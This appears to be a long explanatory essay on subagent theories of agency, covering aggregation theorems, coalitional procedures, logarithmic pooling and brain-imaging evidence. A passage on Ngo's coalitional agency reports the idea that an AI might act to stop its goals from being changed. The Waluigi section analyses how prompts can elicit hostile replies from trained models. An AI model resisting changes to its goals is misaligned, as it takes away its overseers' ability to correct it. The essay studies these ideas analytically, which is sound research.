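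If Bob doesn't get the job, someone could offer to let the couple move to Boston for a small fee, since they would have preferred Boston if California had never been possible. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse and keep to their plan, so the exploiter would gain nothing. *On The Independence Axiom* makes the same point about Peter Hammond's 1988 proof, which derives independence from two requirements: that an agent carries out its plans, and that it judges each choice only by what is still possible. An agent that meets the first requirement but not the second can violate independence without being exploited. This is the resolute choice that *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects, so a reader's view of circular preferences may determine their view of independence too.

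Readers of Garrabrant also objected that a utility function can represent the couple if it treats "Atlanta after a lost job offer" and "Atlanta when there was never an offer" as different outcomes. This distinction seems more reasonable here than in most cases, because the couple do care about the chance Bob had. But it makes the merged agent's utility depend on things that might have happened, unlike a weighted sum of the couple's utilities for the three cities.

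Another reader suggested that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off than in Atlanta. Garrabrant answered that he had chosen a large decision because compensation might not be possible. The same reader argued that the couple has a rule for making decisions rather than preferences of its own. That objection would also apply to many of the composite agents in subagent models.

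### Subagents with different beliefs

Fixed weights also fail when subagents disagree about the facts. In Critch's full example, the robot will see the colour of the cake before dividing it. Alice thinks the cake has a 90 per cent chance of looking red and a 10 per cent chance of looking green, while Bob thinks the reverse. Neither cares about the colour, but they can bet on it.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects |
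|---|---|---|
| Split the cake whatever its colour | 20 | 20 |
| Give it to Alice if red and to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |

Both prefer the bet. A robot that waits until it sees the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. Neither of them cares what colour the cake is, so the robot divides a red cake the same way as a green one, unless several divisions tie for the highest sum. Critch proves that every such robot, even one that breaks ties by colour, is worse than the bet for at least one of them.

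To stay on the Pareto frontier, the robot has to use each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person. It must also multiply each person's weight by the probability that they gave to what it has observed:

new weightⱼ ∝ wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations).

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes the ratio to nine to one. Alice's share of the weight is now 0.9, which is above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. If they had been only 60 per cent confident, her share would have been 0.6 and the robot would have split the cake. If both treat the colours of successive cakes as independent, five red cakes in a row change the ratio to 59,049 to one.

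The weights change in the same way as probabilities under Bayes' rule, but they determine whose goals the robot serves. Critch notes that the robot behaves as if it were unsure whose combination of beliefs and goals is correct, Alice's or Bob's. He suggests that if a person's mind worked like this, a shift towards one goal might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents the result as a generalisation of Harsanyi's theorem, because the weights stay fixed if the parties share beliefs. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) is a later version, published at a machine learning conference. Philippe Mongin had already found the underlying conflict in the 1990s. As Peitler and Schlag explain, he showed that when individuals differ in both beliefs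 and values, a society cannot in general both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximise expected utility with a single set of beliefs.

The bet may not really be an improvement. Alice and Bob can each expect 27 only because at least one of them is wrong. Whatever the colour, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas splitting the cake would have given them 40 in total. Some economists respond to Mongin's result by weakening the Pareto condition when beliefs differ.

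Critch notes that his theorem does not determine the starting weights, and that a robot that always served Alice and ignored Bob would be Pareto-optimal too. He also notes that the theorem assumes Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account, and that it gives them no reason to report their beliefs and values honestly.

Differences in patience cause a similar problem. Suppose one subagent halves the value of a reward for each day of delay, and another doesn't discount at all. Tomorrow the agent can give 3 units to the first or 2 to the second. With equal weights, these are worth 1.5 and 2 today, so the agent plans to favour the second subagent. If it applies equal weights again tomorrow, it will compare 3 with 2 and favour the first instead. To keep to its plan, it must remember that the first subagent now counts for half as much. *Consistent Aggregation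 of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that an agent can combine such goals consistently only if its rewards depend on the past as well as the present.

### Bargaining over procedures

Ngo proposes that merging subagents should agree on a decision-making procedure instead of a utility function. They could in principle agree on a complete plan, which might be Pareto-optimal, but it would have to cover every situation in advance. A procedure can also handle decisions nobody foresaw.

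Each subagent must be able to trust that the others will follow the procedure, so Ngo wants it to be incentive-compatible. His simplest example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. Alice cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, so she gets half by her own standards whichever piece Bob takes. Bob takes the piece he prefers, and neither has to find out what the other wants.

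Other simple options are to put each subagent in charge of one type of decision, to choose a subagent at random for each decision, or to have one subagent choose which of the others to put in charge. Ngo calls agents organised by such agreements coalitional agents. He suggests a different procedure for each part of decision-making:

| What the subagents have to settle | Procedure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
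| Beliefs | Prediction market | Events show who was right |
| Plans | Auction | A single plan must control many actions |
| Values | Vote | No observation can show whose values are right |

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens. A subagent that considers the event 70 per cent likely expects to profit from buying any share priced below 70 cents. Accurate subagents gain money and so have more influence on later prices. Ngo takes Critch's result as evidence that bargaining would tend to lead to something like a prediction market, since in that result influence also shifts towards whoever predicts better.

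Subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward, much as Chang and colleagues' bidders do for single actions. This bidding makes it risky to exaggerate a plan's merits.

Even if each procedure encourages honesty by itself, the combination might not. Suppose the foraging animal uses a prediction market to estimate the risk from predators. Its food subagent could deliberately lose money by betting that open ground is safe, in order to lower the estimate and get the others to let it forage there. The argument for honest trading assumes that traders care only about their profits, but subagents also care about what the agent does.

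### Random ballots and Arrow's theorem

Voting faces a well-known obstacle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- No single member's preferences always decide the group's.
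- The group's choice among some options does not depend on how members rank other options.

The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is different from the independence axiom, which concerns an agent's preferences between gambles. Peitler and Schlag argue that the condition is too strict, because rankings of other options can reveal how much is at stake. They give an example by Pearce in which four of five children prefer x to y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, but the fifth child dies under x and lives under y.

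Ngo suggests random-ballot voting, which Newberry and Ord use in a model of moral decision-making as a parliament. Each subagent names its favourite option, and the agent draws one ballot at random and follows it. A subagent with more votes is more likely to have one drawn. Subagents have no reason to vote dishonestly, because a ballot has an effect only if the agent draws it, and then the subagent gets whatever it named.

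The three subagents whose majority votes formed a cycle would each name a different option, so A, B and C would each have a one in three chance of being chosen. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because the rule produces probabilities instead of a ranking. One subagent determines the result of each draw, but which one isn't fixed in advance.

Random ballots can miss a good compromise. Suppose Alice values x at 10, y at 0 and z at 8, while Bob values x at 0, y at 10 and z at 8. Each can expect 5 if both vote for their favourites, but gets 8 if both vote for z. Ngo sees this incentive to compromise as an advantage, because subagents could form pairs, then larger groups, and eventually a hierarchy of coalitions.

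However, the compromise is not incentive-compatible. If Bob votes for z and Alice goes back to voting for x, she can expect 9 and Bob only 4. Bob has the same temptation, so without some way to enforce the agreement, both may end up with 5 again. Ngo mentions a related weakness, that subagents can begin with extreme positions to win more concessions.

### Would a coalition stay a coalition?

Harsanyi and Critch proved their results, but Ngo's central claim is a conjecture. He proposes that utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would in many cases settle on something like his combination of markets, auctions and votes. He describes the work as tentative and has asked for help making it rigorous.

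Ngo's separate essay *Coalitional agency* gives a reason to expect some subagents to resist a full merger. Many kinds of agent benefit from protecting their existing goals, so an AI might act to stop its goals from turning into a single, simpler one. This doesn't show that the subagents would succeed in resisting, or that they would choose the procedures he has in mind.

One reader thought coalitional agency restricted design unnecessarily, because a single agent could choose to consult other agents and act as their coalition would want without containing them as parts. Another critic pointed out that a basic chess program searches through moves and scores them with a fixed formula, so a useful agent does not need subagents. The chess example counts against the claim that all agents are coalitions, but less against the claim that agents with broad abilities tend to be.

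The same critic argued that coalitions are unstable because subagents could pick a leader at random and obey it, which would turn the whole into an ordinary utility maximiser. Ngo replied that a random leader is very far from the Pareto frontier. In the cake example, that depends on how Alice and Bob value cake. If half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole one 30, a random leader who takes everything gives each an expected 15, compared with 20 from sharing. If half is worth 15 and a whole one is still worth 30, both arrangements give each an expected 15. Ngo's objection therefore holds when subagents gain from sharing, but not in his own version of the cake example. He accepts that coalitions can collapse into dictatorships, as countries do, but thinks that countries that do so tend to lose out to those that don't.

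People also disagree about whether every subagent should have a say in every decision. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Scott Garrabrant rejects the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives axiom* speculates that subagents confined to separate areas may compete to get around the boundaries when these start to break down. Subagents that can openly influence every decision may find it easier to negotiate a compromise.

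Ngo agrees with his critics that coalitional agents and ideal utility maximisers would behave alike if they were good enough at planning. The chess program Stockfish, for example, can ignore ordinary chess intuition because it has calculated so many lines of play. He thinks that agents acting in the real world, even ones far more capable than humans, won't plan that well for a long time. Until then, when one subagent proposes a clever, complicated plan, it is useful to have another that can object from experience, even if it can't find the mistake.

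## Can parts and wholes be described by the same mathematics?

A coalition that governs itself by markets, auctions and votes is made of agents, but it may not be an agent that could in turn join a larger coalition. Jan Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues that we lack good mathematics for agents made of other agents, such as a company and its employees. Game theory describes conflict and cooperation between agents at the same level. Kulveit wants a theory that does the same for the relation between an agent and its parts, and he sets three requirements for it:

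1. The same type of mathematical object represents agents at every level, which makes the theory scale-free.
2. The theory can describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and composite agents that gain agency at their subagents' expense.
3. The objects represent agents, so they have something like beliefs and goals.

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Kulveit gives a cult as an example of a composite agent that takes agency from its subagents. He says that cult members can come to resemble robots carrying out the cult's strategy. This loss of agency is hard to express with utility functions, because the members approve of what they are doing and their utility functions now agree with the cult's. In a family that works well, by contrast, belonging to the family makes each member better able to pursue their own goals.

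Voting models do not meet these requirements. The voters are agents, but the result of the vote is a decision or a contract, which cannot vote at the next level up. These models also describe influence in only one direction. They show how employees' preferences determine a company's policy, but not what it means for the company to want more loyal employees. Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames to divide the world into an agent and its environment. Kulveit says they suit actions better than goals, so they cannot express a cult's desire for more devoted members either.

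Kulveit thinks markets come closer, because traders and the market affect each other. But traders in these models interact only by buying and selling, and a few private deals outside the market can change how the market behaves.

Harsanyi's theorem satisfies two of Kulveit's requirements. A weighted sum of utility functions is another utility function, so the composite agent is the same type of object as its subagents, and it has goals. The theorem can't describe the cult, because adding up utility functions that already agree reveals no conflict. Describing how levels affect one another therefore seems to be the hardest requirement.

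### Goals as predictions

Kulveit hopes to build his theory on mathematics like that of active inference, an approach from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston. Active inference starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. It adds that the brain can also reduce its errors by acting. If you predict that you will soon be holding a cup of tea, but your hand is empty, you can either revise the prediction or pick up the cup.

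In this approach, a goal is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent acts to bring about the outcomes it considers likely. Kulveit likes the approach because it expresses everything as roughly one type of object, a belief.

Filan objects that beliefs and desires seem to work in opposite directions. When the world doesn't match our beliefs, we should change the beliefs, but when it doesn't match our desires, we try to change the world. Kulveit answers that evolution has fixed some predictions so that experience cannot revise them. For example, a cold animal cannot learn to expect a low body temperature, so it has to warm itself up. This explains how a prediction can work as a goal, but the theory still needs to distinguish fixed predictions from ordinary ones. According to Kulveit, the idea that brains predict their inputs is fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, but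 its extension to action is disputed.

### Two ways of pooling

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. To combine subagents, they compare two formulas. Linear pooling averages the subagents' distributions:

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o),

where Pᵢ(o) is the probability that subagent i gives to outcome o, and the weights βᵢ sum to one. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the distributions, each raised to its weight, and rescales the result so that it also sums to one:

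P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z is the total before rescaling.

Suppose a person has two subagents with different ideas about how to spend an evening. Both like dinner with friends best. Subagent 1 also likes opera but can't stand football, and for Subagent 2 it's the reverse.

| | Opera | Football | Dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.749 |
| Subagent 2 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.749 |
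| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.1255 | 0.1255 | 0.749 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool multiplies the two subagents' probabilities for each option and takes the square root. The result is √(0.25 × 0.001), or 0.016, for both opera and football, and 0.749 for dinner. Dividing each value by their total of 0.781 gives the last row. A very low probability from one subagent comes close to vetoing an option, and a probability of zero would veto it completely.

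Linear pooling amounts to picking a subagent at random and letting it decide, much like the random ballots that Ngo suggests for settling values. Logarithmic pooling is closer to Harsanyi's weighted sum. If we treat the logarithm of a subagent's probability for an outcome as its utility, then the composite agent's utility, up to a constant, is

β₁ log P₁(o) + … + βₙ log Pₙ(o).

Exponentiating this sum and rescaling the result gives a probability distribution called the logarithmic pool. The composite agent is therefore a probability distribution, like its subagents, and can join a larger pool. If we replace a subagent with parts that pool to the same distribution, and divide its weight among them in proportion to their weights in that smaller pool, the overall pool stays the same.

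Lee and colleagues chose this utility because training rewards a language model for giving a high log probability to the text it sees. Most language models end by computing a score for each possible next word, then exponentiating and rescaling the scores. If we write these scores as the sum of several sets of scores, the model's output is a logarithmic pool of the distributions that the sets produce.

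The approach also sets a common unit for comparing subagents. Tripling an expected-utility maximiser's utility function does not change its choices, but in this approach, tripling a subagent's utility function would cube its probabilities and rescale them, making its choices more consistent. A subagent that reliably chooses the same outcome therefore counts as caring more than one whose choices vary. This may be misleading if the second subagent's choices vary only because it is confused.

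### When does every subagent gain?

To decide whether a subagent benefits from joining a composite agent, Lee and colleagues compare its expected utility under the pool with its expected utility under its own distribution. Subagent 1's expected utility when it acts alone is

0.25 log 0.25 + 0.001 log 0.001 + 0.749 log 0.749 = −0.570,

using natural logarithms. Under the logarithmic pool, it is

0.02 log 0.25 + 0.02 log 0.001 + 0.96 log 0.749 ≈ −0.445.

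Subagent 2's figures are the same, so both gain. They lose most of their chances of opera and football, but both prefer dinner. Under the linear pool, each would get −1.257, because half the time it would have to accept the other's choice.

Lee and colleagues prove that, when subagents' distributions differ, linear pooling can never help some of them without harming others. One can see why from a formula for the change in subagent i's welfare:

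change in welfare = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the pool is from the subagent's own distribution. A subagent gains only if the pool's entropy is lower than its own by more than this divergence. Linear pooling averages the subagents' distributions, and when these differ, the pool has higher entropy than they do on average. The average change in welfare is therefore negative, so at least one subagent loses.

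This result does not rule out making decisions by random ballot. It assumes that the subagents' distributions stay fixed, but Alice and Bob could both gain from random ballots by agreeing to vote for a compromise.

With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling cannot help every subagent either. Suppose subagent i gives the first outcome a probability of xᵢ, and the pool gives it x. The formula then becomes

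change in welfare = (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

A subagent gains only if the pool makes its favourite outcome more likely, but the pool's probability always lies between the subagents' lowest and highest probabilities. For example, if two equally weighted subagents give the first outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the pool gives it 0.79, so the first subagent gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25. If their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9, they favour different outcomes, the pool gives the first outcome 0.6, and both lose.

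A third outcome makes a compromise possible, as dinner did. Lee and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, any number of subagents can have distributions that let all of them gain, whatever their weights, unless one subagent has all the weight. In their construction, which resembles the dinner example, each subagent strongly favours one shared outcome, gives a small probability to a private outcome, and almost none to the others' private outcomes.

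A third outcome does not always make it possible for every subagent to gain. Suppose Subagent 1 gives opera a probability of 0.98, Subagent 2 gives football 0.98, and each gives 0.01 to each of the other two outcomes. Subagent 1 gains only if the pool gives opera a probability above 0.98, and Subagent 2 gains only if the pool gives football a probability above 0.98. No weights can satisfy both conditions. Lee and colleagues prove that such incompatible groups exist for any number of subagents.

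These limits depend on treating a subagent's probabilities as its utilities. Lee and colleagues begin with a more general definition that separates the two, under which two subagents can both gain even with only two outcomes. Suppose the first subagent produces outcome A 90 per cent of the time but wants B, while the second produces B 90 per cent of the time but wants A. Their logarithmic pool gives each outcome a probability of one half, so each subagent's chance of getting what it wants rises from 10 to 50 per cent.

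### Does the welfare measure make sense?

In general, a subagent's welfare is highest when its favourite outcome is certain, even if the subagent's own distribution, which is supposed to describe its goal, gives other outcomes some probability. Subagent 1's welfare is −0.570 when the composite agent follows Subagent 1's distribution exactly, −0.445 under the pool and −0.289 with dinner every time.

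Subagent 1 can even gain by pooling with a more extreme version of itself. If we cube its probabilities, rescale them, and pool the result with the original at equal weights, the new pool gives opera a probability of about 0.10 and dinner 0.90. Subagent 1's welfare rises to −0.399, which is higher than when it pooled with Subagent 2, although the sharpened copy adds no new goal. Lee and colleagues use such copies in one of their proofs, and show that any subagent gains from them unless it gives every outcome the same probability.

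The logarithmic score has a different effect in forecasting. A forecaster scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happens does best by reporting their true beliefs, because they choose the distribution but don't affect the outcome. The pool does change how often each outcome happens, while the subagent's scoring formula stays fixed, so making the best-scoring outcome more common raises the subagent's average score.

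One can defend the measure by treating the probabilities as the result of imperfect choices. Subagent 1 then always wants dinner most but sometimes ends up at the opera, and joining the pool helps it choose more reliably. But in that case the logarithmic pool isn't the best agreement available, because both subagents would prefer dinner every time. A composite agent that maximised the weighted sum of their utilities would always choose dinner. The logarithmic pool turns that sum back into a distribution, so it doesn't always choose dinner, and both subagents do worse than they could.

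One could instead measure a subagent's loss by how far the pooled distribution is from its own. Each subagent would then do best acting alone, so no pool could benefit any of them. The theorems about mutual benefit therefore depend on the assumption that a subagent wants its favourite outcome to occur more often than it would choose that outcome by itself.

### Splitting an agent into subagents

A scale-free theory should let us divide agents as well as combine them. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be written as the logarithmic pool of two or more different subagents, however many we choose. We can pick all but one of the subagents almost freely, then solve for the last.

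Suppose a person chooses opera, football and dinner with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. We describe the person as two subagents with equal weights, and give the first the probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. To find the second, we square each of the person's probabilities, divide it by the first subagent's probability for the same option, and rescale the results to sum to 1. This gives about 0.77, 0.18 and 0.05. The two subagents pool to exactly the person's distribution, although we picked the first one arbitrarily.

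We can even insist on including several particular subagents, because others can cancel out their effects. Being able to describe an agent this way is therefore no evidence that it contains those parts. The same is true of Wentworth's committees, which can fit any preferences without cycles. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports Ngo's stricter suggestion that a part counts as a subagent only if it can respond strategically to its situation in the wider world. The factoring theorem doesn't require subagents to have this ability.

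Requiring every subagent to gain from the pool rules out some decompositions. For example, no subagent can gain from joining a pool that gives every outcome the same probability. Splitting an agent into slightly different copies of itself generally fails this requirement too, because to a first approximation one copy's gain is another's loss. But if a distribution can be divided so that every subagent gains, so can all sufficiently similar distributions.

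When a subagent gains, its parts don't necessarily gain too. Suppose we divide Subagent 1 into two equally weighted parts, A and B. Relative to the other outcomes, Part A favors dinner a tenth as much as Subagent 1 does, and Part B favors it ten times as much.

| | Opera | Football | Dinner | Welfare acting alone | Welfare in the pool with Subagent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.749 | −0.570 | −0.445 |
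| Part A | 0.767 | 0.003 | 0.230 | −0.559 | −1.534 |
| Part B | 0.032 | 0.0001 | 0.968 | −0.144 | −0.283 |

Both parts lose although Subagent 1 gains. Part A loses because it wanted opera and now gets dinner. Part B loses because it now gets dinner slightly less often than before and has to accept more football. Lee and colleagues prove that any group in which every subagent gains can be redescribed, without changing the pool, so that at least one of the new parts loses. Whether everyone benefits therefore depends on how finely we divide the composite agent.

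This lets the theory describe one kind of conflict between levels, where a company benefits from a merger that harms its employees. It does not yet capture Kulveit's point about cults, because the pool determines which outcomes happen but cannot change its members' distributions to make them more devoted. Lee and colleagues also analyse the pool at a single moment, while a cult changes its members over time.

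### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the Waluigi effect, an observation about language models. After developers train a model to be helpful, for example, users may find it easier to get hostile replies from it. The effect is named after Luigi's rival in Nintendo's video games. Lee and colleagues represent the helpful persona, Luigi, and its opposite, Waluigi, as subagents in a logarithmic pool.

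Suppose a model can give either a helpful or a hostile reply. Luigi gives helpful replies 80 per cent of the time, Waluigi 20 per cent, and a neutral subagent 50 per cent. The pool's odds of a helpful reply are then

4^(Luigi's weight − Waluigi's weight).

| | Luigi | Waluigi | Neutral | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 67% |
| More Luigi, same behaviour | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 67% |
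| More Luigi, same Waluigi | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 70% |

If we raise Luigi's weight by 0.1 but require the model to behave as before, Waluigi's weight must also rise by 0.1. Lee and colleagues prove a more general version for small changes. If Luigi's weight rises and the model's behaviour changes less than Luigi alone would have changed it, some opposing subagent must gain weight or some subagent aligned with Luigi must lose it.

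The crucial assumption is that behaviour hardly changes. Developers often limit how far training moves a model so that it keeps its other abilities, but they train it to be helpful in order to change its behaviour. In the last row of the table, the model becomes more helpful without giving Waluigi more weight. The model could also keep its behaviour steady by taking weight from another helpful persona.

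Lee and colleagues conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise if it is the only opposing subagent and no aligned subagent loses weight. This case is impossible as stated, because they count neutral subagents as aligned. The weights must sum to one, so if Luigi and Waluigi both gain weight, another subagent must lose some. The conclusion makes sense if a neutral subagent can lose weight, as in the table.

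Even then, the model gives no more hostile replies than before. To explain why hostile replies become easier to elicit, we have to assume that a prompt can change the weights. For example, if a prompt removed Luigi and kept the other weights in the same proportions to each other, helpful replies would fall to 41 per cent with the original weights, but to 28 per cent with the weights in the second row.

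Lee and colleagues also argue that developers can reduce bad behaviour more by first bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it than by only strengthening Luigi. Their proof treats each persona as a direction in which developers can adjust the model. If Waluigi adds a new direction, and moving along it affects the bad behaviour, developers can reduce that behaviour more with an adjustment of the same size.

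For example, if the existing directions can reduce the chance of bad behaviour by 0.12 of a percentage point, and a new direction at right angles to them could reduce it by 0.05 by itself, the best combination achieves

√(0.12² + 0.05²) = 0.13.

The calculation leaves out the downsides of bringing out Waluigi, including anything harmful the model does before developers suppress it. It also holds only for small adjustments, and the advantage disappears if developers could already adjust the model in that direction.

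All of this is theoretical. Lee and colleagues present the analysis as a mathematical baseline and say that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are informal names for components of a probability model. The components need not correspond to personas inside a trained network, and whether any do is a separate question.

### When does a group have an intention?

A reviewer of Kulveit's post proposed another way to treat parts and wholes alike. The reviewer asks whether we can interpret a decision as intentional, and applies this test to both individuals and groups instead of combining subagents by a formula.

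An agent chooses a decision d from a set D. The outcome depends on d, on the state of the world, and possibly on chance. We can say that the agent intended d if some beliefs and utility function would make d its only best option. The beliefs can include the idea that the state of the world depends on the agent's decision. To apply this test to a group, we treat its members' decisions as one joint decision and everyone else's as part of the world.

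In the reviewer's example, two agents each choose heads, tails or a fair coin toss. Suppose both choose the toss. The first agent may have intended this, because it might want the two results to match but believe that the other would pick tails if it picked heads, and heads if it picked tails. Tossing the coin would then give it an even chance of a match, while either fixed choice would give it none. The same reasoning applies to the second agent.

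The pair cannot have intended to toss both coins. Tossing both gives each of the four results a probability of one quarter, so its expected utility is the average of the four utilities. At least one result is at least as good as that average, and the pair could have chosen that result directly. Tossing both coins is therefore never the pair's only best option, whatever its utility function. If the agents had chosen heads and tails instead, the pair could have intended that, because its utility function might value that result above all others.

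The test treats individuals and groups as the same type of object, with beliefs and goals, and it shows that a group of intentional agents need not have an intention of its own. But it is too permissive, because if two strangers in different cities happen to choose heads and tails, the pair passes, since some utility function fits what they did. Dennett faced the same problem with his lectern example and dealt with it by asking whether the ascribed goals improve our predictions. Kulveit similarly calls something an agent if a description in terms of goals is short and efficient, as in "the cat is chasing the mouse".

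The reviewer calls the model extremely simplistic and thinks a fuller version would first need a better theory of single agents. The reviewer is also less convinced than Kulveit that levels of agency matter, but sees a practical use for the test. If a person made of many subagents still counts as one agent, then an AI system meant to serve that person's goals might be able to ignore the subagents.

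## What evidence is there that brains and neural networks contain subagents?

Lee and colleagues' factoring theorem lets us divide almost any agent into subagents on paper. Good evidence that a brain or a neural network contains subagents would therefore be an observation we would expect from a system with subagents but not from a single agent. Choices are the easiest thing to observe, and economists have worked out how much we can learn from them.

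### How much can choices reveal?

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, asked how many rankings it takes to explain a person's choices if different choices can follow different rankings. One of their examples is a diner who chooses chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Explaining both choices takes two rankings of the dishes, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without, and we could attribute each ranking to a subagent. But the diner may have the single goal of eating well, and choose steak only when frog's legs are on the menu because a restaurant that serves them probably has a good cook.

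With enough rankings, we can explain any choices at all. Suppose another diner chooses from menus made up of soup, fish, pie and curry, and picks fish when all four are available. We take a dish that she does not pick from the full menu, such as soup, and write three rankings:

- fish first, soup second
- pie first, soup second
- curry first, soup second

If she picks fish, pie or curry, the ranking with that dish at the top explains her choice. She picks soup only when at least one other dish is missing from the menu, and the ranking with the missing dish at the top explains that choice because soup is the best of what remains. Three rankings therefore explain every possible pattern of choices among four dishes. By the same method, N − 1 rankings explain every pattern of choices among N options.

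Kalai and colleagues also prove that almost all patterns need that many rankings when N is large. If a diner's choices among 30 dishes fit just two rankings, the fit is very unlikely to be an accident, since nearly every pattern would need 29. It shows that the choices have some structure, though the structure may come from the menu, as it did with the frog's legs.

The smallest set of rankings that fits someone's choices can also be the wrong explanation for them. A voter might place the candidates on a line from left to right and always pick the middle one. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this voter may be balancing two opposed considerations. Their method cannot find those two, because it assumes that each choice follows a single ranking. With 100 candidates, it needs at least 41 rankings and possibly as many as 91. To explain someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake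 to avoid looking greedy, it needs three rankings for eight slices and four for sixteen. If the number of subagents grows with the number of slices, the method is probably using the wrong selection rule.

Observers can test a subagent model if it fixes the selection rule in advance. Suppose that, in the model, an animal first rules out any place that is clearly more dangerous than another on offer, then picks the remaining place with the most food. If the animal picks the burrow mouth over open ground when those are the only two options, and picks it again from a long list that includes open ground, the model predicts that it will never pick open ground from a shorter version of that list that includes the burrow mouth. A single such choice would refute the model. The burrow mouth passed the safety test on the long list, so it will pass on the shorter one, and open ground will lose to it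 on safety or food, as it did when they were the only two options.

A general description of the rule is not restrictive enough. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies models that combine several utility functions by a procedure with a few simple properties. Under one further assumption, about scale, these models generally need at most five utility functions for each "mistake", or departure from consistent choice. A model of someone who makes four mistakes might therefore need up to 20 subagents, too many to explain much. Even under a strict rule like the animal's, more than one pair of rankings usually fits the same choices.

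Researchers can learn more by looking inside the agent for a part whose activity tracks the value of one goal while the whole agent weighs several.

### One valuation system or two?

In 2004 the psychologist Samuel McClure and three colleagues looked for two such parts in the human brain. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, a 2012 review, describes theirs as the first brain-imaging study of choices between earlier and later rewards. They started from a formula that economists use for impatience. A reward worth u has a value of u if it comes at once, but only

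β × δᵗ × u

if it comes after a delay of t, where β and δ are numbers between 0 and 1. The first number marks down every delayed reward by the same proportion, and the second marks it down a little more for each day of waiting. If β is 0.8 and δ is 0.999, then $11 tomorrow is worth $8.79, so a person takes $10 today instead. If both payments are a year further away, β applies to both and the person prefers the $11.

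McClure's group proposed that the two numbers reflect two brain systems. On this view, the limbic system, a set of areas closely involved in reward and emotion, responds mainly to immediate rewards, while the lateral prefrontal cortex and associated areas value rewards at any delay. Such systems would be good candidates for subagents because they would often favour different options.

The researchers scanned 14 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Participants chose between a smaller sum and a larger one that came at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, and the dates from the same day to six weeks ahead. Several areas, including the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, responded more when one of the sums was available that day. Lateral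 prefrontal and parietal areas responded to every choice, whatever the delay, and more strongly when the choice was difficult.

The relative activity of the two groups of areas also matched what people chose. In choices that included money that day, the lateral prefrontal and parietal group was more active than the limbic group when participants chose to wait. When they took the early money, the two groups were about equally active. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) reports consistent results from thirsty people choosing between small drinks, such as 2 millilitres now or 3 millilitres in five minutes.

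However, an option is usually worth more today than later. Under the hyperbolic formula that Ainslie uses, with a discount rate of 0.05 per day, $20 in two weeks is worth only about $11.80 today. A single system that registered the value of each option would also respond more to choices that included money today. The 2004 comparison therefore cannot distinguish a system for immediate rewards from a system for value in general.

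In *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, Kable and Glimcher (2007) had participants choose between a fixed immediate sum and a delayed sum that varied in size and delay. They used each participant's choices to estimate how steeply that person discounted the future, then calculated what each delayed sum was worth to them. For example, $40 in 30 days is worth about $30.80 to someone with a discount rate of 0.01 per day, but only $16 to someone with a rate of 0.05. If the immediate offer is $20, only the first person will wait.

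They found that activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex followed these personal values. McClure's group had assigned the same three areas to the impatient system. If those areas responded mainly to immediate rewards, their activity should have fallen more steeply with delay than the values implied by the person's choices. It fell only as steeply as those values did, so the areas seemed to represent the whole person's preferences.

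The 2012 review found no agreement on what each area contributes to such choices, but later imaging results mostly fit Kable and Glimcher's account. *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity* found that part of the ventral striatum was more active when participants chose the larger, later reward than when they chose the smaller, sooner one, whereas a system that favours immediate rewards should show the opposite. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* found that activity in the striatum and the adjoining part of the prefrontal cortex varied with the difference between the two options' discounted values, and noted that earlier studies had found the same.

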